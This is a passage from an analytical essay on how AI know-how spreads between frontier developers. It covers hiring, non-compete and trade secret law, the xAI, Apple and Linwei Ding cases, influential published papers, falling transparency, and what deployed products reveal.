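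Meta's account gives the strongest reason to think that know-how mattered. Meta says its team rebuilt its training methods from scratch over nine months and that it can now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. That is a more than tenfold rise in Meta's efficiency, $E_F$ in the previous section's ratio. But Maverick was a weak model and a year old, and rivals had also become more efficient since its release.

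Research on hiring gave some reason to expect a worse result. *When do firms learn by hiring?*, a computer simulation study, found that struggling firms that hire aggressively may learn less effectively in complex environments, because the recruits give conflicting advice. It also found that existing employees can pull a firm back to its old methods. Meta may have avoided the second problem by discarding most of its old methods. It also cut around 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025.

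The recruits probably helped a great deal. Meta was already rich when it built Llama 4, so money without the right people had not been enough. But no comparable company spent the same amount on compute without also hiring heavily, so no one can say how many of those sixteen months the recruits saved.

### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

DeepSeek is a test of whether a follower needs to hire from the leader. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the careers of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five major papers. Only 24 percent had ever had ties to an American institution, and most of those had spent just one year in the United States.

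Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, added the papers on the V3.2 and V4 models, bringing the total to 356 authors. They found affiliations for 271. Of these, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had held an American affiliation at some point, and most of those are now in China.

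Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten are known to have spent their whole careers in China. The 80 authors with American experience are also the most cited group. Foreign training therefore seems to have mattered more to DeepSeek than the 53.5 percent figure suggests. But an American affiliation can mean a year at a university rather than a job at OpenAI. The published findings do not identify any group of people hired from the American leaders.

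DeepSeek did well without such a group or any known equivalent of Meta's hiring spree. R1 had matched o1-preview within a few months. In mid-August 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Meta's new Muse Spark 1.2 on the ECI, though DeepSeek had introduced V4 about four months earlier, in April.

A developer can therefore get to within about half a year of the frontier without hiring from the leader. DeepSeek may well have picked up know-how in other ways, and Meta has since moved well past that level. It is still unclear whether a developer can close the last few months of the gap without people who have worked at the frontier.

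### Movement towards the leaders

Hiring often helps the leader more than the follower. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI at the time, so those moves helped close the gap. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the two leaders, so people who join it from DeepMind or Meta bring know-how to a company already ahead.

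Leading labs can also hire back the people they lose. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all members of the founding team at Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI. Others left for Meta. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that some had received "insane packages" to return to OpenAI, and suspected that OpenAI also wanted to make it harder for Thinking Machines to raise money. By June Zoph was leaving OpenAI for the second time.

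Some knowledge flows back to a researcher's old employer even if the researcher never returns. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* reports that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite patents of the firms that hired them. Former colleagues presumably stay in touch, and the old employer has reason to watch what the departed employee does next. A leader that loses a researcher to a follower may therefore learn some of the follower's ideas.

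Money also strongly affects where researchers go. Established companies can offer larger salaries, more compute and stock that employees can sell sooner. This puts small start-ups at a disadvantage, but it also let Meta, a follower with more money than most leaders, hire people with experience that would have taken years to build up. Hiring therefore does most to narrow the gaps between rich American companies. It explains less about the Chinese developers, which, as Kahn and Goldman point out, do not compete for the same people.

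## Non-compete clauses, trade secret suits and prosecutions

A company that loses a researcher to a rival has three main legal tools. A non-compete clause in an employment contract bars the employee from working for a competitor for a set period after leaving, and the employer doesn't have to show that any secret has leaked. A trade secret suit covers only specific confidential information, but it can protect that information for as long as it stays secret. A criminal prosecution can send a thief to prison if prosecutors prove the theft beyond reasonable doubt. Only the non-compete keeps a researcher's judgment and experience away from a rival, but it is void in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters.

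### Where non-competes are legal

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, which dates from 1872, voids any contract that restrains a person from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". The main exception lets someone who sells a business promise the buyer not to compete with it. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to allow the narrow restrictions that employers had long hoped courts would tolerate, and struck down a clause that kept a departing accountant from serving certain clients for 18 months.

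Two statutes extended the ban at the start of 2024. One applies it to clauses that employees signed in other states or countries, and lets workers sue an employer that tries to enforce one. The other makes it unlawful to include such a clause in a contract.

Californian employers also can't agree not to hire from each other, because antitrust law forbids it. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies over such agreements, and the companies agreed to stop. Four of the six later paid $415 million to settle with their employees.

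Most other states enforce non-competes within limits. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule against nearly all of them, estimating that they bound about one in five American workers. A federal judge in Texas threw the rule out that August, two weeks before it was to take effect, ruling that the agency lacked the power to make it. The agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. The loss of the rule changed little for frontier AI, since most of its American developers already operate under California's ban.

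English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than that interest reasonably requires. In 2023 the British government proposed capping non-competes at three months, but it never legislated. In November 2025 a new government asked for views on several options, including a cap and an outright ban.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, was using non-competes under English law. Some people working on Gemini had six-month clauses and some senior researchers had twelve-month ones, and the company paid them while they waited. A rival that is six months behind and keeps pace will take about six months to reach the level the leader had on the day a researcher resigned. A six-month clause therefore ends at about the time the rival reaches that level. After twelve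 months, much of what the researcher knows about specific models will concern things the rival has already matched. Good judgment about which experiments to run stays useful for longer, and neither clause does much to keep it from a rival.

### Evidence that non-compete law matters

AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston. The two regions were close rivals in the 1970s, but by the end of the 1980s Silicon Valley was well ahead. Saxenian credited its culture, in which engineers changed jobs often and discussed their work with people at competing firms, while Boston's big companies kept their work in-house and prized loyalty.

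The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that the law explained much of this culture. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so an engineer there who wanted to join a competitor might have to wait a year or two. Without California's ban on non-competes, Gilson argued, companies would probably not have chosen to let engineers move freely, even if all of them gained from it, because each would like to bind its own staff while hiring freely from everyone else.

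Boston and Silicon Valley differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish the effect of California's ban on non-compete clauses. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that computer workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similarly high in California's other computer clusters, which fits Gilson's account because the ban is statewide. But they found no such difference in other industries, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

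The best evidence on non-competes comes from Michigan, which apparently legalised them by mistake in 1985. The state had banned them since 1905, but a new antitrust law repealed the ban along with a batch of older statutes. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found no sign that legislators had intended to legalise non-competes. The change is useful for research because employers had not lobbied for it in response to a trend that was already affecting how often people changed jobs.

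The study used patents to follow inventors from one employer to another. It compared Michigan with states that did not enforce non-competes either before or after 1985. If $M$ is the rate at which Michigan's inventors changed employers and $C$ is the rate in the comparison states, the estimated effect is

$$(M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of anything that changed in all the states at once, such as a recession. Marx and colleagues also adjusted for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to the other states. The fall was steepest among inventors with employer-specific skills and those in narrow technical fields.

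An 8 percent fall means most of the inventors who would have changed jobs still did. The effect on frontier AI researchers might be larger, since many of them are specialists, or smaller, since a rival that offers someone millions of dollars can also wait for their non-compete to expire. The study missed anyone who didn't file patents with both employers. It shows that the law can slow the movement of skilled people, but it gives no reason to think non-competes would come close to stopping it.

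### What a trade secret plaintiff must prove

Californian employers therefore depend on trade secret law. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say these suits are increasing because companies compete fiercely for engineers and AI technology lacks other legal protection.

To win a suit under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company must show that its information is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily work it out, and that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. It must also show that the defendant misappropriated the secret, meaning they acquired it by improper means, or disclosed or used it without permission, and knew or should have known that this was wrong. Improper means include theft, bribery and persuading someone to break a duty of confidence. Reverse engineering and independent discovery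 are lawful.

Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* describes a July 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California. The court ordered a new trial because the jury was wrongly told that the defendant had to prove others could lawfully have discovered the claimed secrets. This burden of proof matters in AI, where several companies often work on the same idea.

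Courts do not treat an employee's general skill and knowledge as the employer's property. People can't leave their skills behind when they change jobs, so protecting those skills would amount to a permanent non-compete. An AI researcher's sense of when a training run is about to go wrong is general skill. The exact mix of data used to train a particular model can be a trade secret, even if the researcher has memorised it and taken no files.

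Even knowledge of what failed can qualify as a trade secret, but in practice a company would find such a secret very hard to defend. It would have to show that a rival skipped an experiment because of something a recruit said, and not just because the rival thought the idea unpromising.

Some American courts have gone further and barred people from new jobs on the theory that they would inevitably disclose secrets there. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that delayed a former PepsiCo manager's start at Quaker Oats by several months. A California appeals court rejected this theory in 2002 because it would create a non-compete that the employee had never signed. The federal act also forbids judges to restrict people's employment merely because of what they know.

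### xAI v. OpenAI

Lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI tested how far trade secret law applies when one frontier developer hires from another. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, nearly all for OpenAI. That August, xAI sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI a month later, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

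The allegations ranged from serious to minor. *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (Courthouse News Service, 2026) reports that one engineer allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that OpenAI later withdrew its job offer. Another allegedly copied files that included a recording of Musk discussing the company's plans. Two employees were messaging the same OpenAI recruiter on an encrypted app around the time they took material. Another employee tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centers after starting at OpenAI, and two were not accused of taking anything.

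Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 because the complaint described what xAI's former employees had done but almost nothing that OpenAI had done. It contained no facts to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts, or that the recruits had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. Lin wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets" was not misappropriation. Otherwise a company could be liable whenever it hired someone who had improperly taken files from an old job. Lin thought that xAI might have a claim against a couple of the employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant.

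xAI filed a new complaint in March, which turned on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI was lagging in reinforcement learning techniques that Li understood, and that it had used the interview to get at the secrets behind Grok 4. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. Asking candidates about their past work is a routine part of hiring, Lin wrote, and an employer that did so should not have to fear a lawsuit. The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) adds that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers even knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. OpenAI says that Li never worked there. xAI's separate suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was still active in June.

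Lin found that xAI had not alleged enough for its case to proceed, which left open whether OpenAI had learned anything from xAI. This is difficult for employers because the best evidence that a rival used their secrets is usually in the rival's own records, which a plaintiff may not get to search unless the court lets its complaint proceed. A job interview is also an efficient way to pass on knowledge without leaving files behind. A candidate who explains why one approach to reinforcement learning worked better than another may save the listeners months of work, whether or not they hire the candidate.

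If xAI's case had gone further, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used what was taken. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes this as one of the hardest questions in such cases. An expert can compare two pieces of source code line by line, but nobody can tell from a model's weights where its developer got the idea for a training method.

### Apple v. OpenAI

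In its July 2026 suit against OpenAI, Apple alleges much more about the hiring company's own conduct. The defendants include Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, who spent 24 years at Apple, and the engineer Chang Liu. Apple alleges that Tan asked job candidates to bring Apple components to their interviews and told departing employees to hide where they were going. It says Liu kept an Apple laptop and used it to download dozens of confidential files, according to Shultz's account of the filings in *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). Tan and Liu broadly deny the allegations.

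OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI and had sent himself confidential documents just before he left. It also claims that Apple encourages staff to keep work files in personal accounts, then uses its access to those accounts to accuse people who leave. Apple denies using the rehired employee to get OpenAI's secrets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI says 400 people have joined it from Apple.

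The dispute concerns consumer devices, so the outcome will not directly affect anyone's lead in AI models. Trade secret law also works better for hardware, because components and design files are easier to trace than an idea about training. Losing or settling such a case can be expensive. Shultz recalls that Uber paid $245 million to settle a claim by the self-driving car company Waymo.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

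Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centers that train its models. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied 1,255 internal documents, about 14,000 pages, into the notes app on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, more than 2,000 of those pages contained trade secrets. The secrets covered Google's own AI chips, the network hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

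During this period a Beijing start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. Ding later founded another company, Zhisuan, and told investors that it could copy and improve on Google's system. Google was slow to notice. The Wire China reports that pasting text into the notes app removed the labels that Google's security software relied on. In early December 2023 investigators spotted some uploads, but they had Ding sign a statement that the files were gone and closed the case. They reopened it later that month only because someone told Google about a talk Ding had given to investors in Beijing.

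On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a longer maximum sentence, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence and let the theft counts stand.

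The problem was timing, because Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023 and the evidence of plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. At an earlier hearing, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The verdict, which the Justice Department had called the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, lasted less than seven months.

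Ding faced up to ten years in prison on each theft count. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding's appeal was still under way in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

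On 19 October the State Department added sanctions against Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor that had bought 7 percent of Ding's company. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of these entities' shares or debt. The department imposed the sanctions under a 2023 law that it had first used only that February, against a Russian broker. They apply to companies that an American court might never reach. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise. In Ding's case, prosecutors had also alleged that he deceived MiraclePlus, partly by inventing a reference from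 a Google vice president, so the sanctions may do more to make Chinese investors check a founder's story than to punish anyone who planned a theft.

There is little sign that the stolen files helped any Chinese developer. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent them to anyone, and Zhisuan had only three employees besides him. An expert paid by the defence found it "very implausible" that anyone could use the documents to rebuild even part of Google's system, but prosecution witnesses considered the technology extremely valuable.

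The Chinese companies that Ding approached for jobs had similar doubts about his experience. According to a recruiter, one company worried that Google's systems were so self-contained that its engineers might struggle elsewhere. A design that depends on Google's own chips and software is of limited use to a company without them.

### What people remember, and the price of stopping them

In August 2022 the chairman of the Beijing start-up asked Ding whether material in Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. He was only partly right, because a specific secret stays protected even in someone's head. But he was close to right about what employers can enforce. Google's logs of Ding's uploads helped to convict him, and employers have no such record of what an engineer remembers or tells a new colleague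 in conversation.

The law therefore gives researchers good reason not to take code or documents when they leave, and gives their new employers good reason not to ask for them. It does much less to stop researchers from taking the know-how that makes them valuable recruits.

A government that wanted to close this gap could allow non-competes everywhere, or let courts block moves that seemed likely to spread secrets. But the leading labs might lose more than they gained. Anthropic hired far more people than it lost in 2025, so a rule that made everyone wait a year before joining a competitor would have delayed far more arrivals than departures, at least among recruits from competitors. Such a rule would have helped DeepMind more at the time, because many of its people were leaving for rivals.

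A company that binds only its own staff avoids that problem, but the clause may deter candidates, who can see it before they sign. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair over their notice periods and non-competes, and he advised people not to sign such contracts. Evidence from Michigan suggests that the best people may be the hardest to keep this way. *Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that after 1985 inventors became more likely to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was strongest among inventors with the most-cited patents and the most collaborators. A leading AI company outside California that tightened its contracts could lose similar people to rivals in the state.

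Tighter employment contracts in London or San Francisco would also do little to slow a follower like DeepSeek, which is not known to have recruited a group of people from the leading American labs.

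## Papers, technical reports and what products reveal

DeepSeek could learn a lot from American developers without hiring their staff, because those developers published their methods for years. Three papers explain much of how to build a modern language model: Google's on the Transformer, OpenAI's on GPT-3 and DeepMind's on Chinchilla.

### The Transformer

Until 2017, most networks that processed language were recurrent. They read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before, so adding chips did little to speed up training. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed a network that handles all the words at once. For each token (a word or part of one), it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with every token's key and uses the results to take a weighted average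 of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

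"Attention Is All You Need" contained nearly everything a rival needed to copy the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues gave the number and size of the layers and the formula for the learning rate, and they released their code. They used public translation data, and their larger model trained in three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips. But they couldn't say how well the design would work in models thousands of times bigger.

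OpenAI built its first GPT model on the Transformer within a year of the architecture's publication. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how quickly later models grew. The largest had about 100 million parameters (weights) in 2018 and 17 billion in early 2020. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft all built some of these later models.

### GPT-3

Brown and colleagues announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They found that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training, and that larger models were better at this. Rivals learned that a very large model was worth building before they had spent millions of dollars on one.

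The paper also has a table of settings for eight model sizes. The smallest model had 12 layers and a learning rate of 0.0006, and the largest had 96 layers and a learning rate a tenth as high. A company might otherwise hire a researcher to learn things like which learning rate works at full size. OpenAI did not release the weights or the training code, did not identify two collections of books in the training data, and wrote little about what had gone wrong.

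According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, though it did not announce Gopher for another year. Meta took 23 months to release OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3. Ben Cottier's study estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on GPT-3, including experiments and trial runs, and that Meta spent about $6 million on its copy. Meta therefore spent about an eighth of the original cost, far below the 65 percent that Mansfield found for industrial products, though it also had newer chips. Meta's engineers still had to solve many problems themselves. Hardware failures forced them to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months.

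The effect of the GPT-3 paper is hard to separate from the effect of knowing that the model existed. Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 percent range of one to eighteen months. He could not tell how much of the speedup came from the paper and how much from hype or inside information.

### Chinchilla

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any increase in compute on size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind's Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to check this. In March 2022 they reported that size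 and text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and was trained on more than four times as much text. It took about as much compute to train as Gopher and did better on most tests.

Anyone could apply the rule with a calculator. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, which took about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. If the number of tokens $D$ is 20 times the number of parameters $N$, a budget of $C$ operations gives $N = \sqrt{C/120}$, so the same compute would have been better used to train a model with 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. DeepMind kept Chinchilla's weights and training text private, but rivals, including OpenAI, needed neither to use the rule. Eleven months after the rule was published, Meta announced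 its first Llama models. The largest had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's proportions.

### How much progress came from published ideas

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which ideas had made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, they count it as a tenfold gain. They trained small language models without improvements such as newer optimizers (the rules that turn errors into changes in the weights), and found that most of these improvements gave less than a twofold gain.

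The Transformer was different. They compared it with the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, and found that its advantage grew with compute. It was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, the trend gives a 352-fold gain from the Transformer. Chinchilla's rule adds 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the share due to the Transformer and Chinchilla is a ratio of logarithms:

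$$\frac{\log(352 \times 3.7)}{\log(3360)} \approx 0.88$$

Two ideas, both published by Google's laboratories, therefore account for 88 percent of the gain. This suggests that publication is an enormous channel, though the estimate has limits. Gundlach and colleagues could count only the improvements they knew about, so anything a company kept secret is missing. An earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The largest model in the Gundlach study also had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation.

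Better training data may also explain the missing gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text raised efficiency 12-fold, while newer designs raised it 3.7-fold. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued for the same conclusion.

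Patel and Han mostly measure something different from Gundlach and colleagues, so the two studies' findings don't necessarily conflict. Patel and Han's oldest design, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, and they chose the best balance of model size and amount of text for every combination, so their results couldn't show the gains from either of the two big ideas. Together, the studies suggest that published designs brought the largest gains up to 2022 and that data mattered most among the other improvements. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering of text may matter less for large models. They also used only public text, so their results can't show how much better the leaders' private data is.

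Gundlach and colleagues' figures also imply that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If one developer has ten times another's compute and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the leader's effective advantage rises from 10-fold to 22-fold. But if Google had kept the Transformer secret and nobody else had found it, the same figures would put Google's advantage in the thousands by 2023. Publication therefore helped the developers with the most compute more than it helped others, but it also kept the others from falling much further behind.

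### The leaders stop publishing

OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4 ran to about a hundred pages, mostly on test results and safety. It described the model as a Transformer pre-trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of compute, the make-up of the data and the details of training, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at that point. The report still gave rivals one useful hint, that small experiments could be a good guide to a very large run, since OpenAI had accurately predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

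Google also tightened its rules on publishing AI research. In February 2023 Jeff Dean told its AI researchers to hold off sharing their work with outsiders, according to a Washington Post report that Slashdot (2023) discussed. Dean complained that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had added a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI, as Nolan recounts. One DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

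An embargo only delays rivals. If a follower needs three months to train a model with a new technique, a six-month embargo would put its model at least nine months behind the date when DeepMind could have submitted the paper. Nine months is longer than the average Chinese lag, so the delay could matter if rivals cannot find the technique on their own.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were especially secretive about training data and compute. Some of the fall comes from new questions and newly added companies, but Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

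In 2026 the secrecy extended to outside reviewers who test models for safety. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI pushed for a say over what reviewers could publish, fearing that people working inside the companies would take secrets to rivals. One idea was to ban reviewers from working at two labs at once. OpenAI says that it removes secret details without approving whole reports, and Anthropic says that the account does not fit all of its work with reviewers. The fear is reasonable, since a reviewer who sees how two companies train their models could carry know-how between them, much as a new recruit does. But if companies can cut material from reports, the public has to trust that they cut only secrets and not embarrassing results.

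### Detailed reports from China

Chinese developers have published much more about how they build their models. DeepSeek's report on V3, from December 2024, gives the number of parameters (671 billion, of which the model uses 37 billion for any one token), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the chip-hours used, along with the methods that kept costs down. One was MLA, the memory-saving technique. A Transformer normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it writes, but MLA stores a compressed version.

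Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 explains how the company trained a trillion-parameter model without the sudden jumps in error that can ruin a large run. Moonshot started with Muon, an optimizer that the independent researcher Keller Jordan published in 2024, and added a limit on the size of the attention scores. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes the stages of training and gives the training data as 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects.

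Followers now publish most of the detailed writing about how to train large models, so leaders have more to read than they publish themselves. Some richer companies use this work. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta hoped to build some of DeepSeek's advances into its own systems. Meta was not the leader then, but it had far more compute than DeepSeek.

The leaders probably benefit only modestly from the Chinese reports. In Patel and Han's experiments, a year of public progress in model design made training about 24 percent more efficient, while a year of progress in data made it 51 percent more efficient. The Chinese reports reveal much more about design than about data. They usually give the amount of text but not the text itself or the exact filters. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged only 30 points on the transparency index, lower than Anthropic, Google, Amazon and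 OpenAI as a group. But the index also covers things like usage policies, which don't help a rival train a model, so a company can score badly and still publish useful engineering.

### Clues in the product

A company that publishes nothing still has to sell something, and rivals can study how it behaves, what it costs and how fast it runs. Speed gives a rough idea of size. To write a token, the chips must read every weight that the model is using from memory. If they can read $B$ bytes a second, each weight takes up $b$ bytes, and the model writes $s$ tokens a second for one user, then the number of weights in use is at most

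$$N = \frac{B}{b \times s}$$

Suppose a rival measures 100 tokens a second and guesses that the service runs on eight Nvidia H100 chips with one byte per weight. Each chip reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the model uses at most 268 billion weights per token. Real systems read more slowly than this, and at half the speed the estimate would be 134 billion. The hardware guess could easily be wrong, and companies can generate several tokens at a time, so the estimate might be several times too high or too low. Comparing two models from the same company is more reliable. If a cheaper version runs three times as fast on the same equipment, it probably uses about a third as many weights per token.

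Epoch AI's Anson Ho reasoned in this way that OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly had several times fewer parameters than the full versions. Yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time in direct comparisons. A rival can learn from this that a much smaller model can come close to the full one on everyday requests, and can focus its experiments on small models with some confidence that they will succeed. It cannot learn from the speed how OpenAI trained the small model.

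Price is a similar clue, because it puts a rough ceiling on running costs unless the company is selling at a loss. People also let technical details slip. A year after OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on stage that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. When academics built RoseTTAFold, they knew little more about AlphaFold 2 than that it used attention and predicted a protein's shape directly from related protein sequences.

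A developer can cut off most of these clues by keeping a model in-house, where rivals can't time its responses or question it, but then the developer can't earn anything from selling it. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear that their strongest unreleased models are too unsafe to release, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

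### What secrecy costs

Researchers like to publish because papers build their reputations. *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of Cottier's study, found that this gave people at leading laboratories a strong incentive to disclose training details. A company that stops its researchers from publishing may lose some of them, as Zeki suspects happened at DeepMind.

Papers also help companies find people to hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR makes rejected papers and their reviews public, so the study could compare accepted authors with rejected ones whose papers had similar ratings. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 3 percentage points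 after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that.

Five years later, people who made such a move published about 46 percent fewer AI papers relative to researchers who had taken tenure-track university jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result, along with nearly 2,000 in other areas of computer science. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 AI researchers and likewise found that those who went into industry published less, though they also patented more.

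The figure of 1,050 is rough, because some researchers may have published unusually often just before moving in order to get hired, which would make the later fall look too steep. Secrecy cannot explain all of the fall, since people at companies also spend time on products. The six companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and the data end in 2023, before DeepMind's embargo. Most importantly for rivals, researchers who moved to the big companies went on to produce a greater number of highly cited AI papers. Up to 2023, the move to industry seems to have deprived the public of many ordinary papers, but not of the influential ones that rivals were most likely to use.

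Secrecy about data also makes it harder to tell how good a model is. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A high score may therefore mean that some of the answers were in the model's training data, and neither customers nor rivals can easily check.

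## When several developers find the same technique independently

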